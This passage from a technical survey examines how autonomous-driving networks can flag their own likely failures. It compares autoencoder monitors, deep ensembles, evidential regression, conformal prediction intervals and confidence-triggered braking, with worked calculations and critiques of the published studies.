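The last column covers the drives in altered conditions. The study's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77% detection rate, but the results table gives 4.6%. False alarm rates are percentages of three-second windows, so 4.6% means roughly one false alarm a minute in perfect weather. The stricter threshold reduces this to about one every 25 minutes but misses 44% of the failures.

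A much simpler autoencoder with one hidden layer did almost as well, detecting 72% of failures at the looser threshold. DeepRoad, an earlier method that compares each image with a sample of training images, detected 33%. *DeepGuard* (Hussain, Ali and Hong, 2021) later presented another autoencoder monitor for the same simulator and reported detection rates of 80%, 83% and 93% with the three driving networks, compared with 76%, 76% and 81% for SelfOracle.

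SelfOracle's lead time looks generous, since a car at 30 mph travels more than 50 metres in four seconds, and performance fell only slightly when the team required a warning about six seconds ahead. They caution that the gradual build-up of the injected weather may explain the long lead time. If fog thickens over half a minute until the car leaves the road, the reconstruction error will be high long before the departure, but glare that appears one second before a bend would leave no time for such an early warning.

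Reconstruction error can also stay low when a badly trained network steers the wrong way on a clear, familiar road, because the image is normal and the autoencoder reproduces it well. The reconstruction error may rise only once the car is in an unusual position, when little time remains to react.

### Why separately trained networks disagree

A deep ensemble can detect some problems of this kind because it compares steering angles. To build one, engineers train the same architecture several times on the same data, each time with different random starting weights and a different random order of images. The car steers by the average of the predicted angles, and their variance is the uncertainty score. Engineers do not have to change the architecture, whereas Grewal and colleagues had to add dropout layers throughout PilotNet to use dropout sampling.

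The members agree on familiar images because training has pushed them all towards the same recorded angles. They can still reach those angles in different ways. Suppose the lane marking and the grass verge always indicate the same steering angle in the training data. One network might learn to follow only the marking, another only the verge, and a third the average of the two. When both features indicate 4 degrees to the right, all three networks predict 4. If snow then hides the verge, and the verge feature falls to zero, their predictions become:

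| Network | Marking and verge visible | Verge hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the marking | 4° | 4° |
| Follows the verge | 4° | 0° |
| Averages both | 4° | 2° |
| Variance | 0 | 2.7 |

The training data did not determine which feature the networks should follow, so they disagree when snow hides the verge. This uncertainty is epistemic, and adding training images with a hidden verge would reduce it.

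The ensemble fails to warn if every member has learned the same shortcut. Three networks that follow the verge would all predict 0 degrees in the snow, with a variance of zero. Random starting weights make different solutions possible but do not guarantee them. Like dropout sampling, ensembles trained with squared error also fail to warn of a box in the lane, because every member steers into it.

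In dropout sampling, the random versions of the network share most of their weights, so a shortcut in those weights affects all of them. This may be why ensembles usually do better, although it does not explain how large the difference should be.

### Ensembles, dropout and reconstruction error on the same failures

Grewal and colleagues compared both uncertainty methods with SelfOracle and with ThirdEye, a monitor based on attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The 265 test failures came from three sets of recorded simulations: one with extreme weather and darkness, one with moderate rain, fog or snow, and one with deliberately faulty driving networks in sunshine. For the uncertainty methods, they trained new PilotNets on more than 32,000 sunny images. They trained 138 for the ensembles and combined them into 30 ensembles of 2 to 120 members.

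All the monitors used the same one-second windows and a threshold taken from a gamma distribution, as in SelfOracle. The table shows the percentage of failures each monitor detected, averaged over warnings one, two and three seconds ahead, followed by the percentage of its warnings that were correct.

| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Faulty networks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
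| Dropout, 32 passes | 96 / 22 | 83 / 26 | 95 / 63 | 92 / 37 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100 / 42 | 89 / 91 | 92 / 100 | 94 / 78 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100 / 42 | 92 / 96 | 95 / 100 | 96 / 79 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 91 | 93 / 98 | 94 / 96 |
| SelfOracle | 95 / 72 | 84 / 44 | 57 / 65 | 79 / 60 |
| ThirdEye | 94 / 19 | 75 / 12 | 95 / 43 | 88 / 24 |

Ensembles detected only slightly more failures than dropout but gave far fewer false warnings. Grewal and colleagues claim in their abstract that ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms". That is nearly true of ensembles of 50 networks, but in extreme weather those of 5 or 10 gave about 14 false warnings for every 10 correct ones. SelfOracle did better there than these smaller ensembles, both in the share of its warnings that were correct and in the study's overall score, which weights detection more heavily than false alarms.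 Grewal and colleagues discuss mainly the averages and do not explain why the share of correct warnings rises from 42% with 10 networks to 100% with 50.

For the faulty networks, SelfOracle, which relies on reconstruction error, detected 82% of failures one second ahead but only 41% three seconds ahead. The ensemble of 10 still detected 87% three seconds ahead. One possible reason for SelfOracle's drop is that its original training images include views from the side cameras, so off-centre views of the road may produce a low reconstruction error.

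In moderate weather, the same ensemble's detection rate fell from 100% one second ahead to 79% three seconds ahead. At 30 mph, a car travels 40 metres in three seconds, which is enough for automatic braking on a dry road. But three seconds is only half of the six that Bojarski and colleagues allowed for a human to take over.

The ensembles also ran quickly. On a desktop processor, five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image and 50 took 17.7, compared with 13.6 for dropout with 32 passes, 46.9 for dropout with 128, and 12.8 for SelfOracle. A camera recording 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, so all of these except dropout with 128 passes would keep up. Fifty networks needed 1.37 gigabytes of memory, but PilotNet is small, at about 5 megabytes per copy. Computing time, memory, and the effort of training 5 or 50 copies all grow with the size of the network, so an ensemble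 of much larger driving networks might not fit in a car.

### Would a fog detector have passed the test?

Injected weather probably makes the task easier than predicting ordinary errors, because the monitors learned what was normal from sunny images, and fog or darkness changes the whole image at once. A monitor that measured only the density of the fog, with no information about steering, would give warnings throughout a foggy drive and never in sunshine. It would detect 100% of the failures in fog, and if researchers counted false alarms only in sunshine, all its warnings would count as correct. The ensemble of 50 has the same scores in extreme weather.

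Grewal and colleagues are inconsistent about where they counted false alarms. They write that they counted them in normal driving when they describe their metrics, but that they measured the share of correct warnings in the altered conditions when they discuss the results. If they counted false alarms during safe driving in fog, the fog detector would do much worse and the ensemble's result would be far more impressive.

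The SelfOracle study did count false alarms in altered conditions. At the looser threshold, the false alarm rate was 11.9%, up from 4.6% in normal conditions, and the best autoencoder's AUC was 0.92. It therefore distinguished the moments before a failure from safer moments in the same kind of drive. However, the weather varied in strength during each drive, and failures are more likely when it is worst, so a fog detector might also have done well. A more demanding test would compare failed and safe drives on the same bend in fog of the same density.

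The faulty networks' failures are closer to ordinary errors because they happened in sunshine, and the ensembles predicted them very well. But the failures came from existing recordings and the team trained new ensembles, so the ensembles seem to have scored images from drives that other networks had steered. Healthy networks may disagree when a faulty one has put the car in a strange position, but this does not show that they would disagree before their own mistakes.

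Three further features of the test flatter all the monitors:

- Grewal and colleagues chose the best threshold setting for each monitor from its results on the test failures. An engineer would have to choose it before the first failure.
- The simulations averaged three or four failures each, which makes it easier to achieve a high share of correct warnings.
- The car drove on closed tracks without traffic, so the monitors never had to deal with another vehicle's sudden movement.

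The frequency of failures matters most for use on real roads. In normal driving, the ensembles' threshold should falsely flag 0.1% of one-second windows, compared with 1% for dropout and SelfOracle. The later PilotNet needed about one human takeover in five hours of highway driving, which contain 18,000 windows. Over those five hours, the ensemble would raise about 18 false flags and dropout about 180. If each method also detected the one real failure, only about 5% of the ensemble's flags and 0.5% of dropout's would be correct.

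The roughly 190 large errors in Hoffmann and Klein's highway data are a better model of this problem. They occurred on familiar road, and the dropout variance was almost unrelated to them. An ensemble might predict such errors better, but its success in simulated fog is weak evidence for that.

### Evidential regression: four numbers from one pass

Deep evidential regression promises an estimate of epistemic uncertainty from a single network and a single pass. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, start from the Gaussian output layer, which predicts a mean μ and a variance σ². Their network instead predicts a distribution over possible values of μ and σ², described by four outputs γ, ν, α and β:

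$$\mu \sim N\!\left(\gamma, \frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 \sim \text{Inverse-Gamma}(\alpha, \beta)$$

For steering, γ would be the predicted angle. The two kinds of uncertainty follow from the other outputs:

$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}$$

In Bayesian statistics, ν acts like the number of earlier observations behind the estimate of the mean. If an image has ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 8, the aleatoric variance is 4 and the epistemic variance is 1. If ν were 0.1 instead, as if the network had been trained on hardly any relevant data, the epistemic variance would be 40.

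Averaging over the possible means and variances gives a Student-t density for the observed value *y*, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The loss is the negative logarithm of this density plus a penalty:

$$L = -\log \text{St}_{2\alpha}\!\left(y;\ \gamma,\ \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha}\right) + \lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha)$$

The subscript 2α is the number of degrees of freedom, which controls how heavy the tails are. The penalty discourages high values of ν and α where the prediction is wrong. An engineer has to choose the penalty's strength, λ. Amini and colleagues found that setting λ to zero leaves the network overconfident, while a high value inflates the uncertainty.

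They tested the method on estimating distances from single photographs, not on steering. After training on more than 27,000 indoor images, the evidential network had a calibration error of 0.033, compared with 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. Its uncertainty rose on outdoor driving scenes about as clearly as the other methods' did. Moving from indoor rooms to streets is an even bigger change than adding fog to a road, so this test has the same weakness as the simulated-weather test.

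Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, showed that the loss cannot determine the epistemic term. The outputs β and ν enter the Student-t density only through the combination β(1+ν)/ν, so different pairs of values fit the data equally well. Two such pairs, with α = 3, are:

| ν | β | β(1+ν)/ν | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total |
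|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The predictive density is identical in both rows, but the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is reversed. The right split cannot be determined from any amount of training data. The penalty doesn't settle it either, because it favours the smaller ν regardless of the data. For an error of 1 degree, the penalty before multiplication by λ is 11 in the first row and 3.5 in the second.

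Meinert and colleagues then asked why the method still gives sensible results. They trained 50 small networks on a simple curve with added noise and tracked ν during training. The penalty drove ν down quickly where the early errors were large, while ν stayed higher where the network soon fitted the data. The epistemic term therefore mostly reflects how fast the network learned each region. In the same experiment, the aleatoric standard deviation peaked at about 0.7, although the true noise had a standard deviation of 3. The epistemic term did grow outside the range of the training data, so it could still rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones.

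Later work repeats parts of this criticism. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) reports that the training signal vanishes for examples to which the network assigns very high uncertainty, so the network stops learning from them. The paper adds a term to the loss to prevent this. A review, *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), notes that the epistemic term may not shrink to zero with unlimited data, although true epistemic uncertainty should.

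An engineer could still use test drives to set a threshold on the epistemic term, as SelfOracle does for reconstruction error. But the epistemic term's level depends on λ and on the course of training, so the engineer would have to recheck the threshold after each retraining.

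## Intervals with guaranteed coverage: conformal prediction of a vehicle's lateral deviation

Dropout sampling, ensembles and evidential regression produce uncertainty scores that don't guarantee how often the outcome will fall within a given range. Conformal prediction provides this guarantee by adjusting prediction intervals on held-out cases so that they contain the outcome at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The rate holds even for an inaccurate network, as long as future cases are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that reordering the cases would not change their joint probability. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (Reuter, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to predict how far a car with damaged steering will stray from its planned path.

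### Predicting how far a damaged car will stray

The car is a simulated version of MOBILE, a research vehicle whose four wheels can steer, brake and drive independently. If one wheel's steering fails, the control software relies on the others. The driving system must then determine whether the car can still follow a planned manoeuvre closely enough to stay in its lane.

A small neural network makes this prediction from 18 numbers. Six describe the manoeuvre and the road: the direction of any lane change, the speed, the maximum lateral acceleration, the lane width, and the lane's smallest and largest curvature. The other 12 give the remaining steering angle, steering speed and torque of each wheel, from 0 (failed) to 1 (intact). The network outputs an interval for the largest lateral deviation during the manoeuvre. It does not use camera images or drive the car. Reuter and colleagues suggest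 applying the method to end-to-end networks in future, because the method makes no assumptions about the inner workings of the controller whose errors it predicts.

They simulated 15 manoeuvres on each of 222 segments of the ring road in Braunschweig, Germany, with 10 states of damage, for a total of 33,300 runs at 30 to 50 km/h. They stopped any run in which the car strayed by 67.5 cm, roughly the free space on each side of the car in an average lane, and recorded 67.5 cm as its deviation. They set aside 4,000 runs for calibration and 4,000 for testing, and trained the network on the other 25,300. They aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of outcomes fall inside their intervals.

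In one example, the car approaches an obstacle at 50 km/h and must either change lanes or stop. The network gives an upper bound on the deviation for lane changes of different sharpness, and the car rejects any whose bound reaches 67.5 cm. With heavy damage, the results were:

| Maximum lateral acceleration (m/s²) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted upper bound (cm) | 45 | 49 | 49 | 56 | 87 |
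| Deviation in the simulation (cm) | 26 | 29 | 32 | 35 | 68 |

The car rejects only the sharpest lane change, which did reach the cutoff in the simulation. If it had to reject all five, it would stop in its lane. The warning comes before the manoeuvre starts, earlier than a flag raised during bad steering. However, the car must already have detected and correctly measured the damage, and the prediction cannot account for a part that fails halfway through the lane change.

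### Quantile regression and the pinball loss

The network predicts a low and a high quantile of the deviation, such as the 5% and 95% quantiles, which together form a 90% interval. Training with squared error would give the average deviation instead. To learn the *p*-quantile, the program minimises the pinball loss, in which *y* is the recorded deviation and *q* the predicted quantile:

$$\rho_p(y, q) = \begin{cases} p\,(y-q) & \text{if } y > q \\ (1-p)\,(q-y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

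For *p* = 0.95, a prediction that is 10 cm too low has a loss of 9.5, while one that is 10 cm too high has a loss of 0.5. If the program raises its prediction *q* for a group of similar runs by a tiny amount *d*, the loss falls by 0.95*d* for each run whose deviation is above *q* and rises by 0.05*d* for each run whose deviation is below it. These changes cancel when 19 deviations lie below *q* for each one above, so the loss is lowest when 95% of deviations lie below *q*.

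The interval can be narrow on a straight road and wide in a bend, and the errors need not follow a bell curve. But a network may learn the quantiles badly. In *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) found that 90% intervals from quantile networks covered an average of 88.5% of outcomes across 11 datasets. They also cite experiments in which 95% intervals covered well below 50% of outcomes with some training settings.

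### Correcting the interval with 19 calibration cases

Romano and colleagues correct such intervals with calibration cases that the network has not seen in training. For each case *i*, the program calculates how far the outcome lies outside the predicted interval:

$$E_i = \max\{\hat q_{\text{lo}}(x_i) - y_i,\; y_i - \hat q_{\text{hi}}(x_i)\}$$

If the interval runs from 10 to 25 cm and the deviation is 33 cm, the score is 8. If the deviation is 14 cm, the score is −4, because it is inside the interval and 4 cm from the nearest end.

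The next step is to sort the scores and choose one of them as the correction *Q*. With *n* calibration cases and an error rate of α, this is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if necessary. For 19 cases and a 10% error rate, *k* = 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the sorted scores in centimetres are:

−11, −10, −9, −8, −7, −6, −5, −4, −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, **8**, 15

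Only 11 of the 19 outcomes lie inside their intervals, so the network is overconfident. The 18th smallest score is 8 cm, so the program extends every future interval by that much at both ends. If the network predicts 10 to 30 cm for a new manoeuvre, the corrected interval is 2 to 38 cm. If a network's intervals are too wide, the 18th smallest score may be negative, and the same rule then shortens them.

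A 90% interval needs at least nine calibration cases. With eight, *k* would be 9, but there is no ninth score, so only an infinitely wide interval would satisfy the guarantee. A 99.9% interval needs at least 999 cases.

### Why the coverage holds for any network

Consider the 19 calibration scores together with the score that the new case will have. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 20th. It is at or below the 18th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 18 or lower, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. A score at or below *Q* means that the outcome lies inside the corrected interval. In general, if ties have probability zero,

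$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big(y_{n+1} \text{ is inside its interval}\big) \;=\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

The argument does not depend on how the network works or whether it is accurate. An inaccurate network has larger scores and therefore wider intervals. If some scores are tied, the lower limit on coverage still holds, but coverage may exceed the upper limit.

The proof requires exchangeability, which means shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. This holds for independent draws from one fixed population, but generally not for cases drawn from different populations.

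The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. A set of 19 may happen to contain mostly easy cases, which would make *Q* too small. Under standard theory, the true coverage for continuous scores has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration cases and 0.5 points with the 4,000 that Reuter and colleagues used.

### 91% overall but 85% in bends

Coverage can also be uneven across different kinds of road. Reuter and colleagues divided their test runs by the lane's largest curvature, with a limit of 0.003 per metre, equivalent to a bend with a radius of 333 metres. They compared one correction for all runs with a separate correction for each group:

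| Calibration | All runs | Straight or gently curved | Sharper bends |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correction | 90.8% | 94.3% | 84.8% |
| Separate corrections | 90.6% | 90.5% | 90.8% |

With a single correction, the overall coverage looks acceptable, but about 15% of outcomes in the sharper bends fall outside their intervals. The percentages imply that these bends made up about 37% of the test runs and accounted for roughly 220 of the 370 misses. Separate corrections remove the imbalance by widening the intervals in the sharper bends and narrowing them on straighter roads.

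*With Malice Towards None* (Romano, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method to make predictions about people equally reliable for different social groups. The network can learn from all the training data, but each group has its own calibration scores and its own *Q*. The ranking argument still applies within each group, so each group has at least 90% coverage if its cases are exchangeable. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies a similar idea to a one-tenth-scale racing car, with separate error bounds for different regions of the car's possible states.

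The 90.6% coverage is slightly less impressive than it looks, because Reuter and colleagues used the test runs to choose their network. They kept only candidates whose coverage on those runs was within one percentage point of the target, then picked the one with the shortest intervals. However, this selection cannot explain the gap between 94.3% and 84.8%.

The choice of groups is a bigger concern. In a statistical test for uneven error variance, curvature scored 370, while a simpler variable, whether at least two of the damage factors were at 0.1 or lower, scored 2,685. The team still grouped by curvature because it gave the best results in training, and they do not report coverage by severity of damage. The intervals could therefore be unreliable for cars with two nearly failed steering parts, the cars that most need a warning.

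As the number of groups grows, each soon has too few calibration cases. Ten yes-or-no variables define 1,024 groups, so 4,000 calibration cases would leave about four in each, fewer than the nine needed for a finite 90% interval. Guaranteeing coverage for each individual image is even less feasible, because the exact image will hardly ever recur.

### Separate guarantees for four traffic scenarios

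Shu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees*, grouped cases by type of traffic. Their network predicts several possible paths for each vehicle over the next eight seconds, and conformal prediction adds a region around every point on those paths. The data come from nuPlan, which contains more than 1,300 hours of real driving. They calibrated each scenario separately and measured both the coverage and the average area of the regions:

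| Scenario | Coverage, 90% target | Area (m²) | Coverage, 95% target | Area (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 88.3% | 233 | 93.7% | 657 |
| Intersection | 91.6% | 691 | 95.8% | 1,313 |
| Roundabout | 92.8% | 118 | 96.5% | 390 |
| Normal driving | 96.9% | 96 | 99.0% | 529 |

Coverage during lane changes is slightly below both targets. Without the number of test cases, it is hard to tell whether this is due to chance or a failure of the assumptions. Coverage in normal driving is well above the target, so the regions for normal driving are larger than necessary.

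At intersections, the average region for the 90% target has the area of a square with 26-metre sides. It will usually contain the predicted vehicle, but an autonomous car that avoided the whole region could hardly enter the junction. The coverage is also easier to achieve because a prediction counts as correct if the true path stays within the regions around any one of the predicted paths, but a planner doesn't know in advance which one that will be.

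According to the study's list, the "roundabout" group consists of scenes at pick-up and drop-off areas, so its guarantee has little relevance to roundabouts. A car must also identify which group applies before it can choose an interval. It can get the curvature of the road ahead from a map, but it may not detect that another driver is about to change lanes.

### Consecutive frames and changed conditions

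Frames from one drive are not exchangeable with frames from another. If a network steers badly because of low sun, a large error in one frame makes a large error in the next frame much more likely. The new score is then no longer equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. Calibrating on 60,000 frames from 20 drives may give little more information about a new drive than 20 separate cases would.

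A random split of the frames hides this problem, because it makes frames from the same drives exchangeable. The measured coverage will then be close to the target, but the guarantee applies only to other frames from those drives. The same limit may apply to the Braunschweig simulations, where each road segment appears in 150 runs. If the team split the runs at random, nearly every test segment was also in the calibration set, and coverage on a different road could be lower.

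One remedy is to treat a whole path as a single case. A simple way to cover all its points together is to divide the permitted error rate among them. For an eight-second path with 80 points and a 10% error rate, the interval at each point may miss only 0.125% of the time, which requires at least 799 calibration paths and makes the intervals very wide. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls this approach naive and instead gives each path one score, the largest of its weighted errors. Shu and colleagues use a copula to model how errors at different times are related, which also allows smaller regions. Both methods still require new paths to resemble the calibration paths.

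Snow, an unfamiliar town or a different car can break that assumption. *Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle* (2024), the predecessor of the Braunschweig study, states that its guarantee holds only for test data from the same distribution as the calibration data. Reuter and colleagues also exclude unfamiliar conditions, and they warn that real-world tests are needed because all their runs were simulated.

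Weighted conformal prediction, one of the variants that *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) describes, can correct for a change in the mix of inputs. If bends are twice as common on the new road, calibration cases from bends get twice the weight. But this can't correct for snow if the calibration data contain no snowy cases.

Another variant does not need exchangeability at all. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error rate used for the interval after every outcome:

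$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here err is 1 if the last interval missed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working error rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises the rate by 0.001. If the rate reaches zero, the interval includes every possible value and cannot miss, so the rate can't keep falling. In the long run, the decreases and increases must balance, which requires one miss for every nine hits. Starting from a rate of 0.1, the share of misses is certain to be within one percentage point of 10% after 9,100 frames, or about five minutes at 30 frames a second.

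This guarantee holds for any sequence of roads and weather, but only for the average over time. The misses can all fall in one bend and be offset by very wide intervals on the next straight. The intervals also widen only after a miss, which is too late to warn of the first large error. The method also requires the true outcome after each prediction. A car can measure its lateral deviation, but when a network is driving, no human supplies the correct steering angle.

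### Conformal prediction from camera images

No published conformal study seems to predict a steering angle from camera images. The closest work predicts other quantities. Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky (2024), in *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty*, combined conformal prediction with an ensemble that reads camera images, and passed the estimated uncertainty to a car-following controller. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023) predicts the chance that an image-controlled racing car will stay safe, with conformal guarantees on that prediction.

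*Lightweight, Uncertainty-Aware Conformalized Visual Odometry* (2023) uses conformalized quantile regression to give an interval for each coordinate of a camera's estimated movement. It also tests a method that divides the possible values into classes and returns a set of classes, which need not be adjacent. The related *Conformalized Multimodal Uncertainty Regression and Reasoning* (2023) scores each calibration case as 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct class, and reports that the predicted uncertainty increases at sharp turns.

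A prediction set with gaps would suit the case of a box in the middle of the lane. An ordinary interval that contains both safe steering angles, −10 and +10 degrees, also contains 0, which steers the car into the box. A classification network like the one Michelmore and colleagues trained could return two separate groups of angles. If the chosen calibration score were 0.95, the set would contain every class with a probability of at least 5%. This would help only if the network had already learned both ways around the box, because calibration cannot add a peak that is missing from the predicted probabilities.

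### Is a wide interval a good flag?

Standard conformal prediction for regression adds the same margin to every point prediction. The coverage guarantee holds, but every interval has the same width, so width cannot be used to flag large errors. Conformalized quantile regression produces intervals of different widths. In experiments by Romano and colleagues, these intervals were also about a third shorter on average than the constant-width intervals of a comparable network at the same coverage.

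The differences in width between intervals come from the quantile network. The conformal correction adds 2*Q* to every width, so it leaves the order of the images, and hence the AUC, unchanged. This may not hold if *Q* is so negative that some intervals vanish. Separate corrections for different groups can change the order, but only by moving a whole group up or down the ranking. For example, a larger correction for bends would flag more bends, but it wouldn't help identify the ones the car will handle badly.

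The same limit applies to the older methods. Dewolf (2021) compared four classes of methods for making prediction intervals and showed that conformal prediction can calibrate those that do poorly on their own. Calibrating dropout this way on Hoffmann and Klein's highway images could correct the coverage, but the variance would still be a poor warning of large errors.

Shu and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals do not directly indicate whether a predicted path is reliable. All intervals for a given scenario and future moment have the same width, so width cannot separate good predictions from bad ones made in the same kind of traffic. They fit curves that relate interval width to average error, then calculate a risk score and discard the part of the path beyond the point where the score passes 0.8. For the same predictions in normal driving, the usable part lasts 3.9 seconds if the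 coverage target is 80%, but only 0.3 seconds if the target is 95%. They do not count how many bad predictions this cutoff catches or how many good ones it discards.

Reuter and colleagues' rule for rejecting lane changes uses the upper end of the interval instead of its width, which makes more sense for safety. In a lane with 67.5 cm to spare, an interval from 5 to 45 cm is harmless, although it is ten times as wide as one from 66 to 70 cm, which extends past the limit. A steering error has no comparable fixed limit, because its danger depends on the road.

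The upper bound also gives the rule a guarantee, because a car that accepts a manoeuvre and then strays beyond the limit must have deviated by more than that bound, which happens in at most 10% of cases. So out of 1,000 exchangeable manoeuvres, at most about 100 should pass the check and then exceed the limit. That is up to 11% of the accepted manoeuvres if 900 pass, but it could be half if the car is so badly damaged that only 200 pass. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) develops a way to control the share of selected cases whose intervals miss the true value, which is closer to what a driver needs to know.

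Even a 10% risk of leaving the lane is far too high. A finite bound with a risk of one in 10,000 would require at least 9,999 calibration cases, and each additional group with its own guarantee would require at least 9,999 more.

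## Cars that slow down or stop when the network is unsure

A flag prevents harm only if the car or its driver responds in time. A car can slow down, stop, keep further from the edge of the road or hand control to a person. These responses differ in how much warning they need and how many false alarms are acceptable.

### Counting how many sampled networks agree

After their 2018 study of dropout sampling, Michelmore and a larger team tested a car that acts on its own uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* uses the CARLA simulator and a version of PilotNet that takes 64-by-48-pixel greyscale images. The network sorts steering commands, which run from −1 to 1, into classes 0.1 wide. Its last few layers are Bayesian, so each random draw of their weights from the posterior gives a slightly different network. The team approximated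 the posterior in three ways: dropout, variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

They defined decision confidence as the probability that a randomly drawn network gives nearly the same command as the one the car has chosen:

$$\eta(x) = P\big(|f^{w}(x) - \pi(x)| \le \varepsilon\big)$$

Here π(*x*) is the chosen command, *fʷ*(*x*) is the output of a network with randomly drawn weights *w*, and ε is a tolerance. For example, if the car chooses an angle of 2 degrees with a tolerance of 1 degree, and 83 of 100 sampled networks give an angle between 1 and 3 degrees, the estimated confidence is 0.83.

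Confidence can differ greatly between images with the same variance. Suppose 90 of 100 networks predict 0 degrees and the other 10 predict 20 degrees. The variance is 36, but with a tolerance of 1 degree the confidence in steering straight is 0.90. If the predicted angles instead followed a Gaussian with the same variance, the confidence would be only 0.13.

Suppose a box stands in the middle of the lane, and half the networks steer left and half steer right. The confidence is 0.5 for either side and 0 for the average, which aims at the box. A car using this measure would be warned against steering into the box, but also against both safe choices. The measure can also miss uncertainty. If every sampled network gives 51% to left and 49% to right, and the program counts only each network's most likely class, the confidence in steering left is 1.0.

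### What 738 samples guarantee

Nobody can calculate the confidence exactly, so a program draws *n* sets of weights and counts the share of outputs within the tolerance. A Chernoff bound gives a sufficient number of draws. If

$$n > \frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}$$

then the estimate differs from the true confidence by more than θ with a probability of at most γ. With 0.05 for both, the right-hand side is 200 × ln 40 = 737.8, so 738 draws are enough. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 18,445 draws. The bound is cautious, because with 738 draws and a true confidence of 0.5, the actual chance of an error above 0.05 is below 1%.

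Only the last layers of the CARLA network vary between draws, so the convolutional layers need to process each image only once. Running the whole network 738 times per image would be too slow. At the speed Grewal and colleagues measured for 128 dropout passes, 738 passes would take about 0.27 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels 7.5 metres.

The guarantee covers only the sampling error. If all the sampled networks have learned to turn the wrong way at a junction, the true confidence and the estimate are both 1.0, and the car turns the wrong way without a warning. The "true" confidence also depends on how the team approximated the posterior. Dropout might give 0.9 and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo 0.5 for the same image, and 738 draws from each would estimate both numbers accurately. The estimate also leaves out uncertainty about the fixed earlier layers, as in Hoffmann and Klein's model.

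### Three warning levels

The car checks the confidence for each image, along with the mutual information, which rises when the sampled networks predict different distributions:

| Confidence | Mutual information | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | Up to 0.45 | None |
| 0.7 or more | Above 0.45 | Slow down |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Any | Slow down and alert the operator |
| Below 0.6 | Any | Brake safely and tell the operator to take over |

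The mutual-information rule adds a milder warning when the sampled networks disagree but the confidence stays fairly high. If 80% of the networks put all their probability on one class and 20% put theirs on a distant one, the confidence is 0.80, but the mutual information is 0.50 (using natural logarithms) and the car slows down. With a 90% to 10% split, the mutual information is 0.33 and the car continues at full speed.

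An estimation error of 0.05 is just small enough to keep a decision with a true confidence of 0.65 in the 0.6 to 0.7 band. With the same error, a decision with a true confidence of 0.61 could trigger either an alert or a full stop.

### An obstacle 40 metres ahead

In the main test, a stationary vehicle blocked the road 40 metres in front of the car. The team trained the network on safe human driving in this scenario, then let it drive without a stopping system and monitored its uncertainty. Mutual information, a measure of that uncertainty, rose sharply as the car approached the obstacle. The team used these drives to choose the warning thresholds, then switched the stopping system on.

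The measure of success was the probability that the car stays safe throughout a drive, estimated as the share of simulated drives in which it did. In unfamiliar conditions, the stopping system raised this probability from 0.00 to 0.90 for the network trained by variational inference, with a margin of 0.05 on each figure. The Chernoff bound applies here too, but the samples are whole drives instead of networks.

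A car that braked at random in the first few metres would also have been safe. The team therefore repeated the test in the training conditions, where the car had a safety probability of 1.00 and never stopped to ask for a takeover. But a monitor that detected only the change in conditions, like the imaginary fog detector in the ensemble tests, could have done as well in both sets of conditions. Mutual information rose close to the obstacle, which suggests that it reflected more than the change in conditions.

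A bigger concern is that the thresholds came from drives in the same scenario as the test. The team had a good reason to use the car's own drives, because each image depends on all the earlier steering, so recordings of another driver may show positions this car would rarely reach. But the thresholds of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.45 might do much worse with a different obstacle or on a bend. The team could have checked this by choosing thresholds on some roads and testing them on others.

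The starting distance also limits the lead time. At 50 km/h, the car would reach the obstacle in 2.9 seconds. Hard braking at 7 m/s² would stop it in about 14 metres, so it would have room to stop automatically. A person who needed the six seconds that Bojarski and colleagues allowed for a takeover would have enough time only at 24 km/h or less.

### Rain on a roundabout

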